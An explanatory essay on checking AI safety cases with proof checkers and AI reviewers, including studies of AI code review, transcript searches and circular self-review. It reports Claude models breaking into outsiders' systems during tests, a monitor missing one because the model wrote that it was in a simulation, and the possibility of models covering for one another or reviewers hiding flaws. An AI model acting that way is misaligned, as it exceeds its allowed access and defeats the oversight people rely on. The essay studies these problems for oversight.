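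The 2009 proof rested on the stated assumption that the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions), the assembly code, the startup code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the machine instructions directly. The hardware assumption mattered in 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they were not supposed to access. seL4's developers had to add a workaround for affected machines.

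The proof was correct. The team had written the assumption down, so when the news broke, users could tell which part of the guarantee was in doubt. A safety case that stated its assumptions as clearly would be much easier to review, even without formal proofs. The seL4 theorem also covers only the operating system's core, so a drone that runs on seL4 can still crash because of an error in its navigation program.

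### What a checker could do for M's case

The proof that nobody would misuse M left out the numbers. A more realistic version of the argument about the app might have these premises:

- **P1.** In the test, M answered 10 of 2,000 requests for malware.
- **P2.** M will answer ordinary users no more often than it answered the testers.
- **P3.** Users will make at most 100,000 requests for malware in six months.
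- **P4.** Each answer causes no more than a stated amount of harm on average.
- **P5.** Five hundred times that amount is an acceptable level of harm.

These premises imply that M will answer at most about 500 requests and that the harm will be acceptable. A proof checker can confirm both steps instantly. Writing the argument this way would also have exposed the missing premise about the number of requests, because the proof fails without it.

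| Part of the argument | What a proof checker can settle | What people have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The steps from P1–P5 to the conclusion | All of it | Nothing |
| P1, the test result | Whether the counts add up | Whether the log labels each answer correctly |
| P2, the test represents real use | Nothing | Whether the testers and their requests resemble future ones |
| P3, the number of requests | Nothing | Whether the forecast is sound |
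| P4, the harm per answer | Nothing | What people could do with the malware |
| P5, the threshold | Whether one number is below another | How much harm is acceptable |

Lean would still accept the proof if 150 answers in the log were mislabelled as refusals, even though P1 would then be false and the expected number of answers would be 8,000.

Statistics can make P2 more precise but can't prove it. If the 2,000 requests were independent random draws from the requests that users will make, ten failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.85% with 95% confidence, or 850 answers in six months. Lean could check that calculation too. But the requests came from 20 people who all wrote in English and had been hired to attack the model. Lean can't check whether they represent future users, so a formal proof would have to assume it, and the assumption would be just as doubtful.

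### Graydon's doubts and Rushby's reply

Researchers have proposed formal safety arguments for decades. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon searched four digital libraries and found 20 papers on the idea. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Graydon asks whether the technique solves a real problem.

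The doubt comes from the kind of mistakes people make. A proof checker catches formal fallacies, which are errors in an argument's form that a reader could still spot if every term were a meaningless symbol. Greenwell and colleagues found 45 instances of faulty reasoning in the three safety cases they studied, and Graydon points out that none was strictly formal. They were problems like ambiguous words, missing evidence and irrelevant reasons.

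Graydon uses a fictional company called Desert Bank to show how a proof checker can accept a bad argument. The argument is that Desert Bank is a bank and banks are next to rivers, so Desert Bank is next to a river. A logic program accepts this proof because it treats both uses of "bank" as the same term. A developer can also assert a bad step as a rule, such as "if the code passed its tests, it will always finish on time", and the checker will apply it as written.

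Formalising an argument takes time, and fewer people can read the result. A safety case has to inform managers and maintenance engineers as well as logicians. If the managers or engineers misunderstand it, the misunderstanding could cause more harm than the checker prevents.

Rushby accepts that some parts of a safety case will never be formal, such as expert judgement and the claim that developers have found all the hazards. As Graydon summarises it, Rushby proposes formalising the rest so that scarce experts can spend their time on the parts that need them. Reviewers who find a document adequate would record their agreement as an axiom. They could then remove an assumption, rerun the checker and see which conclusions fail. Proof checkers had also found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs, which is some reason to think that people miss formal errors.

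Rushby also defends the underlying principle that logic lets people separate the reasoning from the subject matter. Two reviewers who disagree about P2 can still agree on what follows from it, and then argue only about P2. That would have helped in several of METR's reviews, where it was hard to tell how much each piece of evidence contributed to the conclusion.

The earlier example of a 200-step argument illustrates the disagreement. With a 1% chance of a flaw in each step, the argument had a 55% chance of having no flaws left after review. If a checker could verify 150 of the steps, only 50 would need human review, and the chance would rise to 86%. But if only those 50 steps could contain flaws, with a 4% chance each, the chance would still be 55%, and the checker would only save the reviewers time. Greenwell's 45 fallacies suggest that the second case is closer to reality, though three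 safety cases are a small sample.

Nobody seems to have run the experiments that Graydon proposed, such as timing one group of reviewers who look for every kind of fallacy against another who leave the formal ones to a machine. Rushby also called for experiments. AI has weakened the objection that formalization takes too much work, since turning the deductive parts of a safety case into Lean might now take days instead of months. But it hasn't weakened the objection that formalization brings too little benefit, because AI doesn't change which mistakes people make.

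The easiest gain probably comes from trying to formalise an argument, whatever the checker then reports. In an example that Graydon quotes from Charles Haley and colleagues, an 11-line proof shows that only human resources staff can see certain data. To make the proof work, the engineers had to write down its premises. One of them depends on the people who hand out passwords being "honest and reliable", and a reviewer can ask whether they are.

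### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose going much further. They want an AI system to come with a proof that it is safe. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be about probabilities, for instance that the yearly chance of a disaster is below a stated limit.

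For M, the world model would have to cover what users ask for, what M answers, and what happens when somebody releases the resulting malware. P2, P3 and P4 would follow from this model instead of being premises that reviewers judge one at a time. Reviewers would have to judge the model itself, which could be much harder.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) mainly argues that a proof gives certainty about a mathematical model, while people want to be safe in the real world, and that nobody has accurate enough models of biology, human behaviour or large computer networks. Even with a perfect model, somebody would need detailed data about the present state of the world to apply it. The proposal's supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious, as when a bridge engineer assumes heavier lorries than will ever cross. This works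 for bridges because engineers know that assuming a heavier load is cautious. It is harder to say which assumptions about how millions of people will respond to a chatbot are cautious.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on the idea. The largest advance since 2024 has been in writing proofs, which looked like a serious obstacle at the time. AI now writes millions of lines of them. The world models have not improved nearly as fast, and there seems to be no proof of this kind for a general-purpose chat model.

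The approach works best where the specification is short and mathematical and depends little on the physical world. For example, Claude wrote a kernel for Lean together with a proof that the kernel will never accept a contradiction, and users can rely on it without trusting Claude. Developers could plausibly use the same method for parts of a safety case, such as the software that confines a model or controls who can copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). C2, the claim that nobody can steal M, would then rest partly on a proof, although an employee with the right password could still steal a copy.

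### When AI writes the specification

A theorem's statement used to be the easy part to read. Lean's main library, mathlib, has well over 100,000 definitions that human experts have checked, and a theorem that uses only those may take a few lines to state. AI proofs increasingly depend on definitions that AI also wrote. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code. Axiom's statement of the classification of the finite simple groups relies on the 5,600 lines of definitions in the table, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

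According to the same post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. If a definition had accidentally left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But if a definition had accidentally been too broad, the theorem would have been easier to prove and the proof would still have succeeded. An AI writing a safety specification would have an incentive to define "harm" or "misuse" vaguely, because that may make its task easier.

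Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research results that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome the technology but fear that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers, because of either a subtle mistake in the statement or a bug in Lean.

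Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program, however powerful, can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical text. This result concerns the worst case, and people settle most ambiguities by asking the author. But safety cases are far more ambiguous than mathematics, so a developer should expect to spend more time agreeing on what the formal statement means than proving it.

Reviewers can check a specification they didn't write in several ways. They can test it on cases with known answers, as Karazoupis did with the number 20. For a definition of misuse, they might list 30 incidents, some harmful and some not, and see how the definition classifies each one. They can ask someone who hasn't seen the original to translate the formal statement back into plain English. Or two people can write the specification separately and have Lean try to prove that the versions are equivalent.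 If the same AI model writes both versions, they may contain the same misunderstanding, which a proof of equivalence wouldn't reveal.

At 200 lines an hour, one person could read Axiom's definitions in 28 hours, while the roughly 250,000 lines of code that its statement file draws on would take 1,250 hours. Programmers reading their own code at that pace still missed many of the defects, so a second reader and a set of test cases would be worthwhile.

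## Using AI models to find flaws in an argument

A language model can look for flaws that a proof checker cannot detect, such as a word that changes meaning between chapters or a test report that does not support the claim above it. It takes minutes where a person takes hours. How much it finds varies greatly between tasks, partly because researchers differ in what they count as a flaw. They have measured its performance carefully for code, less carefully for scientific papers, and hardly at all for safety cases.

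### Safety cases

In the most direct test on safety cases, *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published assurance cases. They asked the models to follow Tim Kelly's stages, from understanding the argument to criticising it. They used three styles of prompt with five runs of each, and collected 960 reviews. The cases were small, with at most 76 elements each, counting every claim, piece of evidence and note.

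One case concerned a pump that lets patients dose themselves with painkillers. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" as unsupported. Gemini did too, but it also wrongly flagged the claim about underinfusion. Both claims had the label G3, which probably caused the mistake. The models also sometimes failed to list every duplicate label when asked to. A short conventional program would find them all, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

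Nobody has published an agreed list of the flaws in these four cases, so the study could not calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Instead, one co-author scored all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, following guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. On a five-point scale where 1 is best, detailed instructions improved the typical score for informativeness from about 3 to between 1 and 2, though this reflects only what one expert found helpful. The models also marked the four cases, and their marks agreed about as often as chance would predict.

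In an older experiment, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's defeaters with lists written by people. It gave the model one claim at a time from two assurance cases and asked for every defeater it could find. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam, and analysts had already recorded 103 defeaters for it. The other covered a drone's battery, and a co-author supplied 20 defeaters for it. The model fully matched more than half of the 123, partly matched over a third, and missed 17.

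Most analysts would be pleased with that result, but a model that lists enough doubts will match many of the known ones, and the experiment did not count how many of the others were useless. Some were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about the budget. The model did suggest five new defeaters for the battery that the researchers accepted, including one in which the drone uses extra power to dodge obstacles such as birds, which attack drones quite often.

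GPT-3.5 did worst on defeaters that challenged an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim described how the collider's protection system reacts to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output did not include that defeater. The same weakness would matter in M's safety case, where the worst mistake is assuming there are only two ways to reach the model. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and may well do better, but someone needs to repeat the experiment to find out.

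Experts also disagree about which AI-written objections are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' scores for 171 objections about the same CERN system and a car's adaptive cruise control. Each expert scored, from 0 to 2, whether an objection stated what was wrong, where, and why. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. They agreed least about the reasons, although each gave the top score to between 67% and 73% of them.

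Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training a program to predict the experts' scores, which it did fairly well. The program could help sort a long list of objections. But it learned from scores for how specific and reasonable each objection was, and a specific, reasonable objection can still be wrong.

The shortage of test material will be hard to fix. When Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of literature for their taxonomy of defeaters, they often found papers that included part of an assurance case but no defeaters. In all the studies so far, either the researchers or one or two experts they relied on decided what counted as a flaw. None of the systems was a frontier AI model.

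### Code that passes its tests

Reviews of code can be checked more reliably, because running a program can show that it is wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches (proposed changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but by the study's labels 35 were correct and 55 were wrong. The reviewing models could read the rest of the code, run it and write their own tests, but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

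| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |

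The best setting rarely rejected good work but let nearly half of the bad work through. If a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, about 9% of those accepted after a review by Opus at high effort would still be wrong. This is a useful improvement for 12 cents, but far from enough for the last check before a release. The first author's company makes software that uses AI reviewers in this way, so it had no obvious reason to want such an unflattering result.

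The 45% may be too harsh. The researchers rechecked all 90 labels after the reviews and changed 11. A Claude model then judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report might not require the behaviour the failing test checks. Some of the apparent misses could therefore be correct decisions. If people can't agree on what a web framework should do, they will have much more trouble agreeing on whether M's risk is "acceptably low".

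At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 patches without recording any reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Whenever any of the models recorded no reasoning, it approved the patch. An AI model's approval may therefore not show that it examined the work, and anyone who relies on one should at least look at what the model opened and ran.

False alarms are also easy to mismeasure. In an earlier study, Jin and Chen reported that models rejected far more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the test and found that the original verification code never ran one benchmark's checks. With the explain-and-fix prompt, models in the original study rejected an average of 60.7% of correct programs. Farrag's model reviewers rejected 20.3% under the original scoring but only 5.9% with corrected labels,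 compared with 3.7% when they gave only a verdict.

Explanations therefore add about two false alarms per 100 programs if ten of the programs are faulty, but they also give the developer about nine fixes that pass the tests. That is worthwhile for code, and probably for safety cases too, because a person can check a specific complaint much faster than a "reject" with no explanation.

These results are much better than those of AI reviewers in 2025. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time when judging whether 492 AI-written pieces of code were correct. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), nine developers used an AI reviewer for 15 days. Four said it saved them time, and two reported that some of its reviews were factually wrong.

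Mathematical proofs depend less on AI reviewers, because a proof checker can check the steps once somebody has formalised them. An AI grader probably has the same difficulty with a proof written only in prose as it does with the Django patches, since a wrong proof by a competent author looks right almost everywhere.

### Measuring AI reviewers against human comments

Many studies collect the points that human reviewers made and count how many the AI also makes, which avoids having to decide what is really a flaw.

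The earliest large comparison of AI and human review comments used scientific papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes how Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on papers and matched its points with the referees'. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human comments on code into tests that a program either passes or fails, and *SWE-PRBench* (2026) used human comments on 350 real code changes.

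*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studies the material closest to a safety case, which is files of plain-language instructions for how coding agents should behave in a project. These files can contain false or outdated statements, and no test will expose them. One file included an instruction to use a programming language version that did not exist yet.

| Study | Material | Share of human points that AI found |
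|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* | Scientific papers | 31% (Nature journals), 39% (an AI conference) |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Code | About 40% |
| *SWE-PRBench* | Code | At most 31% |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions in prose | 1.3% to 3.9% |

Yang and colleagues compared reviews from three widely used AI products, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, with 1,962 concerns that they had checked by hand. Two people judged every match, and a match required a quotation from the AI's review. Missing content and factual errors made up 24.6% of human concerns and 5.4% of AI concerns, while surface structure made up 2.8% of human concerns and 19.0% of AI concerns. The AI products almost never objected that an instruction was unnecessary, out of date or invented.

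These figures measure overlap with human reviewers, not how many flaws the AI reviewers found. Two good human reviewers often make different points, and GPT-4 overlapped with a referee about as much as two referees overlapped with each other. In the vertical separation case that Greenwell and colleagues studied, reviewer B found only one of reviewer A's 12 flaws, or 8%, but that doesn't make B's review useless. An AI reviewer could also have low overlap with human reviewers and still find real flaws that they had missed.

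Even so, 4% is very low, and differences in taste would not explain why the misses were concentrated in factual accuracy and completeness. The products may have been at a disadvantage, because they are sold as code review tools and 69% of the changes to instruction files came bundled with other files. A model would probably do better if it were given one claim at a time and asked directly to attack it. But someone who pastes a safety case into a general review tool should expect comments on things like its headings rather than on its argument.

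Giving a model more context doesn't necessarily help it find flaws. In *SWE-PRBench*, all eight models found fewer of the issues human reviewers had raised as researchers added context, even though the fullest prompt was only slightly longer than the one that worked best. This is a problem for safety cases, because some of the worst flaws are in how claims fit together, and a reviewer can't find them by reading each claim separately. It may be best to run the model first on each claim and then on a short outline of the whole argument.

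### Field trials on scientific papers

Two large AI conferences have tried AI feedback on real submissions. In the ICLR 2025 trial, the AI gave feedback on referees' reviews, not on the papers themselves. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built from Claude Sonnet 3.5. It read each paper and a referee's draft review, then looked in the review for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One copy of the model was assigned to delete feedback that was wrong or petty. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

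The researchers randomly chose half of some 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback, and 18,946 did. Of the referees who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which reviews had been revised rated the revised ones as clearer and more informative. The trial is good evidence that referees will act on AI feedback after they have formed their own view. It did not measure whether they found more errors in the papers, and the system was not supposed to suggest new errors.

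*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the conference AAAI-26 in which AI wrote whole reviews. A survey of authors, reviewers and organisers drew 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The organisers also inserted errors into published papers and found that their system caught more of them than a language model alone did.

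The survey probably measures how the reviews read more than what they missed, since an author can appreciate a clear and detailed review without knowing that it overlooked a fatal mistake. The inserted errors are a better test, but that test compared one AI setup with another. Medical referees found only about a quarter to a third of planted major errors, so an AI reviewer might match them without being good. To find out whether it does, AI and human reviewers would have to review the same papers.

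### Searching 481 million transcripts

AI reviewers are most obviously useful when there is too much evidence for people to read. A model with access to internal records can also check whether the developer has described the evidence accurately. According to The Next Web, Claude Mythos 5 took 24 minutes to compare a draft of Anthropic's August risk report with such records and made three criticisms.

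In the largest search so far, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in July 2026 for tests that might have had internet access. The agent found three incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, but it missed a fourth, the January incident with Opus 4.6.

In September Anthropic searched again, this time through about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 153,000 hours to read the flagged ones, or 85 years of full-time work. A minute is far too short, since the runs behind the four incidents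 each lasted at least ten hours.

Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test, because the people who designed the second search already knew about them. Checking a random sample of the rest would not help much either. If someone read 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, but that could still leave more than 400,000 transcripts with incidents. For very rare events, a better test is to plant altered copies of known incidents and see how many the search finds.

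The July search seems to have failed because it never covered some of the transcripts, so better judgement about the ones it did cover would not have helped. An ordinary program can easily prevent this sort of failure by listing every record before the search starts and reporting afterwards which ones nobody opened. An agent that chooses where to look doesn't produce such a list unless asked.

A model that reads everything can still miss serious problems. Anthropic later tested new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. They would have caught two of the three incidents that the July search found, but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which was arguably the worst. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. A safety case also repeats its main assumptions many times, so a model reviewing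 one should have to find evidence for each assumption outside the text that states it.

### People working with an AI reviewer

If people and AI models find different flaws, a person working with a model should find more than either would alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 experienced developers, who carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted flaws. The researchers asked each developer to do one review alone, one starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and one starting from a list of every planted flaw, which the researchers presented as AI output to imitate a perfect tool.

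| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete list of planted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported, planted or not (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

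Developers who used ChatGPT's reviews did no better than developers working alone. The reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average. If the developers had found half of the rest, the same share they found when working alone, the total would have been about 71%. That estimate is optimistic, since a model tends to find the easy flaws that people would have found anyway. But the developers added hardly any flaws to ChatGPT's list. They concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and their extra comments were mostly about minor issues. ChatGPT missed a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

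The AI reviews did not save time either, even when the list was perfect, because the developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were small enough to be due to chance.

Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments. The researchers did not classify those comments as true or false, so the 89% is not a measure of how often developers accepted false ones. But if 20 in every 100 comments were false, developers who rejected only 11 must have accepted at least nine false ones. When developers got the complete list, they kept nearly all of it, but everything on that list was true, so this did not test whether they would accept false comments.

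The experiment can't show whether people read less carefully after a model has approved a text, because only one of ChatGPT's reviews reported no issues. They probably would, since the developers paid less attention to lines the AI had not mentioned. Awan's comparison of projects with and without AI agents doesn't settle the question either.

Records from real projects look more favourable to pairing human and AI reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' data, changes to instruction files received at least one substantive comment on those files in 27% of cases when only people reviewed the change, 40% when only AI did, and 67% when both did. The higher rate for pairs may partly be because busier projects use both, and because two reviewers have two chances to comment. The data don't show whether the comments concerned anything serious.

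Tufano and colleagues had only 24 reviews for each condition, and their AI model is now old. A current model would supply a better list, which might make the problem worse, because people who have seen a tool be right 50 times have more reason to stop looking for what it missed.

### Putting the people first

Tufano and colleagues recommend using AI only after a person has finished reading. The ICLR trial worked in that order too, and many referees still improved their reviews. A review of a safety case could go as follows:

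1. At least two people read the argument and write down their objections separately, before they see any AI output. They compare their lists now if they want to use the overlap to estimate how many flaws remain. Starting from the same AI review would send both to the same places and inflate the overlap.
2. The model proposes its own objections. For each one it has to quote the passage, name the claim that would fail, explain why, and say what evidence would settle the matter.
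3. Somebody who is not reviewing mixes in a few objections that are known to be false, without marking them.
4. A person confirms or rejects every objection, opening the evidence where necessary and writing down a reason. Anything that the person can't decide becomes a question for the developer. A claim that attracts no objections from the model gets no credit for it.
5. The reviewers record how long they spent on false alarms and how many of the planted false objections they accepted. If they accepted several, somebody else should go through the confirmed list again.

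*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording objections, based on 46 papers. The form has space for who raised an objection and with what expertise, whether that was a person or a program, which part of the system it affects, why it matters, how it was resolved and what risk remains. It also keeps rejected objections and the arguments against them, so the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. No user study has tested the form yet. Filling one in for every false alarm would take too long, so one line is probably enough for those.

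Reviewers can tell when to stop asking the model for more objections by counting the hours they spend on false ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model makes 200 objections, and that rejecting a false one takes 15 minutes while confirming a real one takes an hour. The reviewers then ask for another 400.

| | First 200 objections | Next 400 objections |
|---|---|---|
| Real, but people had already found them | 18 | 0 |
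| Real and new | 12 | 3 |
| False | 170 | 397 |
| Hours spent on false alarms | 42.5 | 99 |
| Hours spent on real flaws | 30 | 3 |
| Hours per new flaw | 6 | 34 |

The first batch of the model's objections is well worth the reviewers' time. The second takes nearly six times as long per new flaw, and reviewers who have just rejected 100 objections in a row may reject the next real one out of habit. On the middle estimate for Anthropic's risk report, a person could properly check nearly two more claims in 34 hours. Reviewers should therefore go through the model's objections in small batches and return to checking claims themselves once a batch turns up nothing serious.

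## Testing whether AI review is circular

When an AI model reviews a safety case for an AI system, the reviewer may be the same model, or a close relative that the same company trained on much the same data. A review is circular if people can trust it only when the claim under review is already true. A circular review can endorse a whole safety case without giving anyone a new reason to believe it.

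Circularity is a different problem from limited accuracy. A model that misses half of all flaws at random is still useful, because its misses don't depend on whether the system is safe. A circular reviewer may do well when the system is safe but fail when the system is dangerous.

### Four kinds of dependence

A reviewer can depend on the thing under review in several ways. The examples below are variations on M's safety case.

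| Dependence | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is the model under review, or a relative | M labels the log of its own answers | M passes malware that it failed to recognise the first time |
| The reviewers share training | Models from two other companies both assess C1 | Both overlook the English-only testing because they learned mostly from English text |
| AI wrote the case | M drafts the argument for C0 and a similar model reviews it | The reviewer likes the draft because it would have written the same thing |
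| AI produced or graded the evidence | A model writes the 2,000 test requests | The test covers only the tricks that the model thought of |

Several of these already happen at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 monitor much of the company's internal use of Claude models, according to Mowshowitz, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6, the technical document released with it, that staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it.

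Dependence on AI-graded evidence is probably the easiest kind to overlook, because everyone on the review team may be human. If M decided which of its answers counted as refusals, a human reviewer who accepts the total of 1,990 is relying on M. Reviewers should ask developers why they trust their automated graders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an appendix headed "Basis for trust in automated evaluation and monitoring tools", and it would be sensible to require one from every developer.

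### A test for circularity

1. Write down the claim under review.
2. List everything that must be true for a pass to count in the claim's favour. The list will usually include that the reviewer could notice a flaw, would report it, and saw accurate records.
3. Suppose that the claim is false, and go through the list again. If an item would probably fail as well, the review is circular for that claim.

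The third step is necessary because the claim rarely appears on the list word for word. Suppose the company asks M to read the 2,000 logged answers and label each one as a refusal or as malware. The labels are reliable only if M can recognise malware. But C1 could be false because M can't recognise malware when the request disguises it, and then M would also mislabel the answers to those requests, even without bad intentions.

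Now suppose M reviews the security firm's report on C2, the claim that nobody outside the company can copy M. M would be no worse at reading security reports if thieves could copy it. M might still do the job badly, but the review isn't circular. The test therefore has to be run separately for each claim, and a model that can't help with C1 may be a good reviewer of C2.

Anthropic's check on its contractors passes the test. For 11 months, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in that period, The Next Web reports. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. A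 contractor's attempt to make a weapon would not have made Sonnet 5 less honest or less able to recognise biology. Sonnet 5 could have missed something, but that is a matter of its detection rate rather than of circularity.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude models is harder to classify, because Claude read the flagged transcripts. The claim was that Claude models had caused no other serious incidents. If Claude models were breaking into systems and covering for one another, the search would also have found nothing. That seems unlikely, but the search can't rule it out.

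### Why an objection is worth more than a pass

Anyone can check a stranger's claim that 8,051 is divisible by 83 by multiplying 83 by 97. But if the stranger says they looked for factors of 8,051 and found none, the statement is only as reliable as the stranger is honest and diligent.

In reviews of safety cases too, a specific objection is easier to check than a finding of no flaws. If a reviewer objects that "the log shows that M apologised and then supplied the malware in answer 412", a person can open answer 412 and check, whether the objection came from M, a rival's model or an angry former employee. To check "no flaws found", the person would have to repeat the whole review.

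Some specific objections still take a lot of work to check, such as the suspicion that a model deliberately did badly on a test. A dishonest reviewer could also mislead people by raising only minor objections, which would all prove true when checked but would draw attention away from a serious one. People can therefore rely on the objections they have confirmed, but they can't assume the list is complete.

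A reviewer can sometimes back a pass with evidence that others can check. A formal proof is the best example, because the kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. A list of every record the model opened, with a quotation from each, is weaker evidence because it shows where the model looked but not whether it understood what it read.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 20% of safety cases have a fatal flaw, and that an AI reviewer catches 80% of those flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are flawed. The reviewer catches 160 and passes the other 40 along with the 800 sound ones. The chance that a passed case is flawed is

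40 ÷ (40 + 800) ≈ 5%

Now suppose that in half of the flawed cases the flaw is that the models themselves can't be trusted, and that the reviewing model then stays silent. All 100 of those cases pass. The reviewer still misses 20 of the other 100, so the chance becomes

120 ÷ (120 + 800) ≈ 13%

Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps very little, because they will eventually catch the last 20 flaws but will all fail to report the same 100.

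| Reviews that the case has passed | Flawed cases left, out of 1,000 | Chance that a passed case is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% |
| One AI reviewer that always reports what it finds | 40 | 5% |
| One AI reviewer that stays silent when models can't be trusted | 120 | 13% |
| Two reviewers like that | 104 | 11.5% |
| Any number of reviewers like that | At least 100 | At least 11% |
| One reviewer like that, then a person who catches 30% of flaws | 84 | 9.5% |

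The last row assumes that the person is equally likely to catch either kind of flaw. The 30% catch rate is about what medical referees achieved with planted errors. A person with that rate does more good than an unlimited number of similar AI reviewers, as does anyone who catches more than a sixth of the flaws that the first AI reviewer missed.

One half is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true share. If models reported no flaw in a tenth of the flawed cases, the chance of a flaw would never fall below about 2.4%, which might be tolerable for some decisions. Two people who disagree about how much an AI review is worth may be disagreeing about this share, so each should write down their estimate of it.

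Developers can also unintentionally make a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a safety case contains a fatal flaw, and the developer keeps rewording the text and resubmitting it until the AI reviewer stops objecting. If the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of missing the flaw each time, the chance that it misses the flaw at least once in five attempts is 67%. Anyone relying on the final pass should ask how many earlier drafts failed and what the developer changed.

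### Claude's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a two-page review of its misalignment argument by Claude. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Claude began by pointing out that it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models", The Next Web reports. It judged the section candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

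- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment, although it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

Claude also disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worthwhile to address in more detail given more time, but it published the report anyway.

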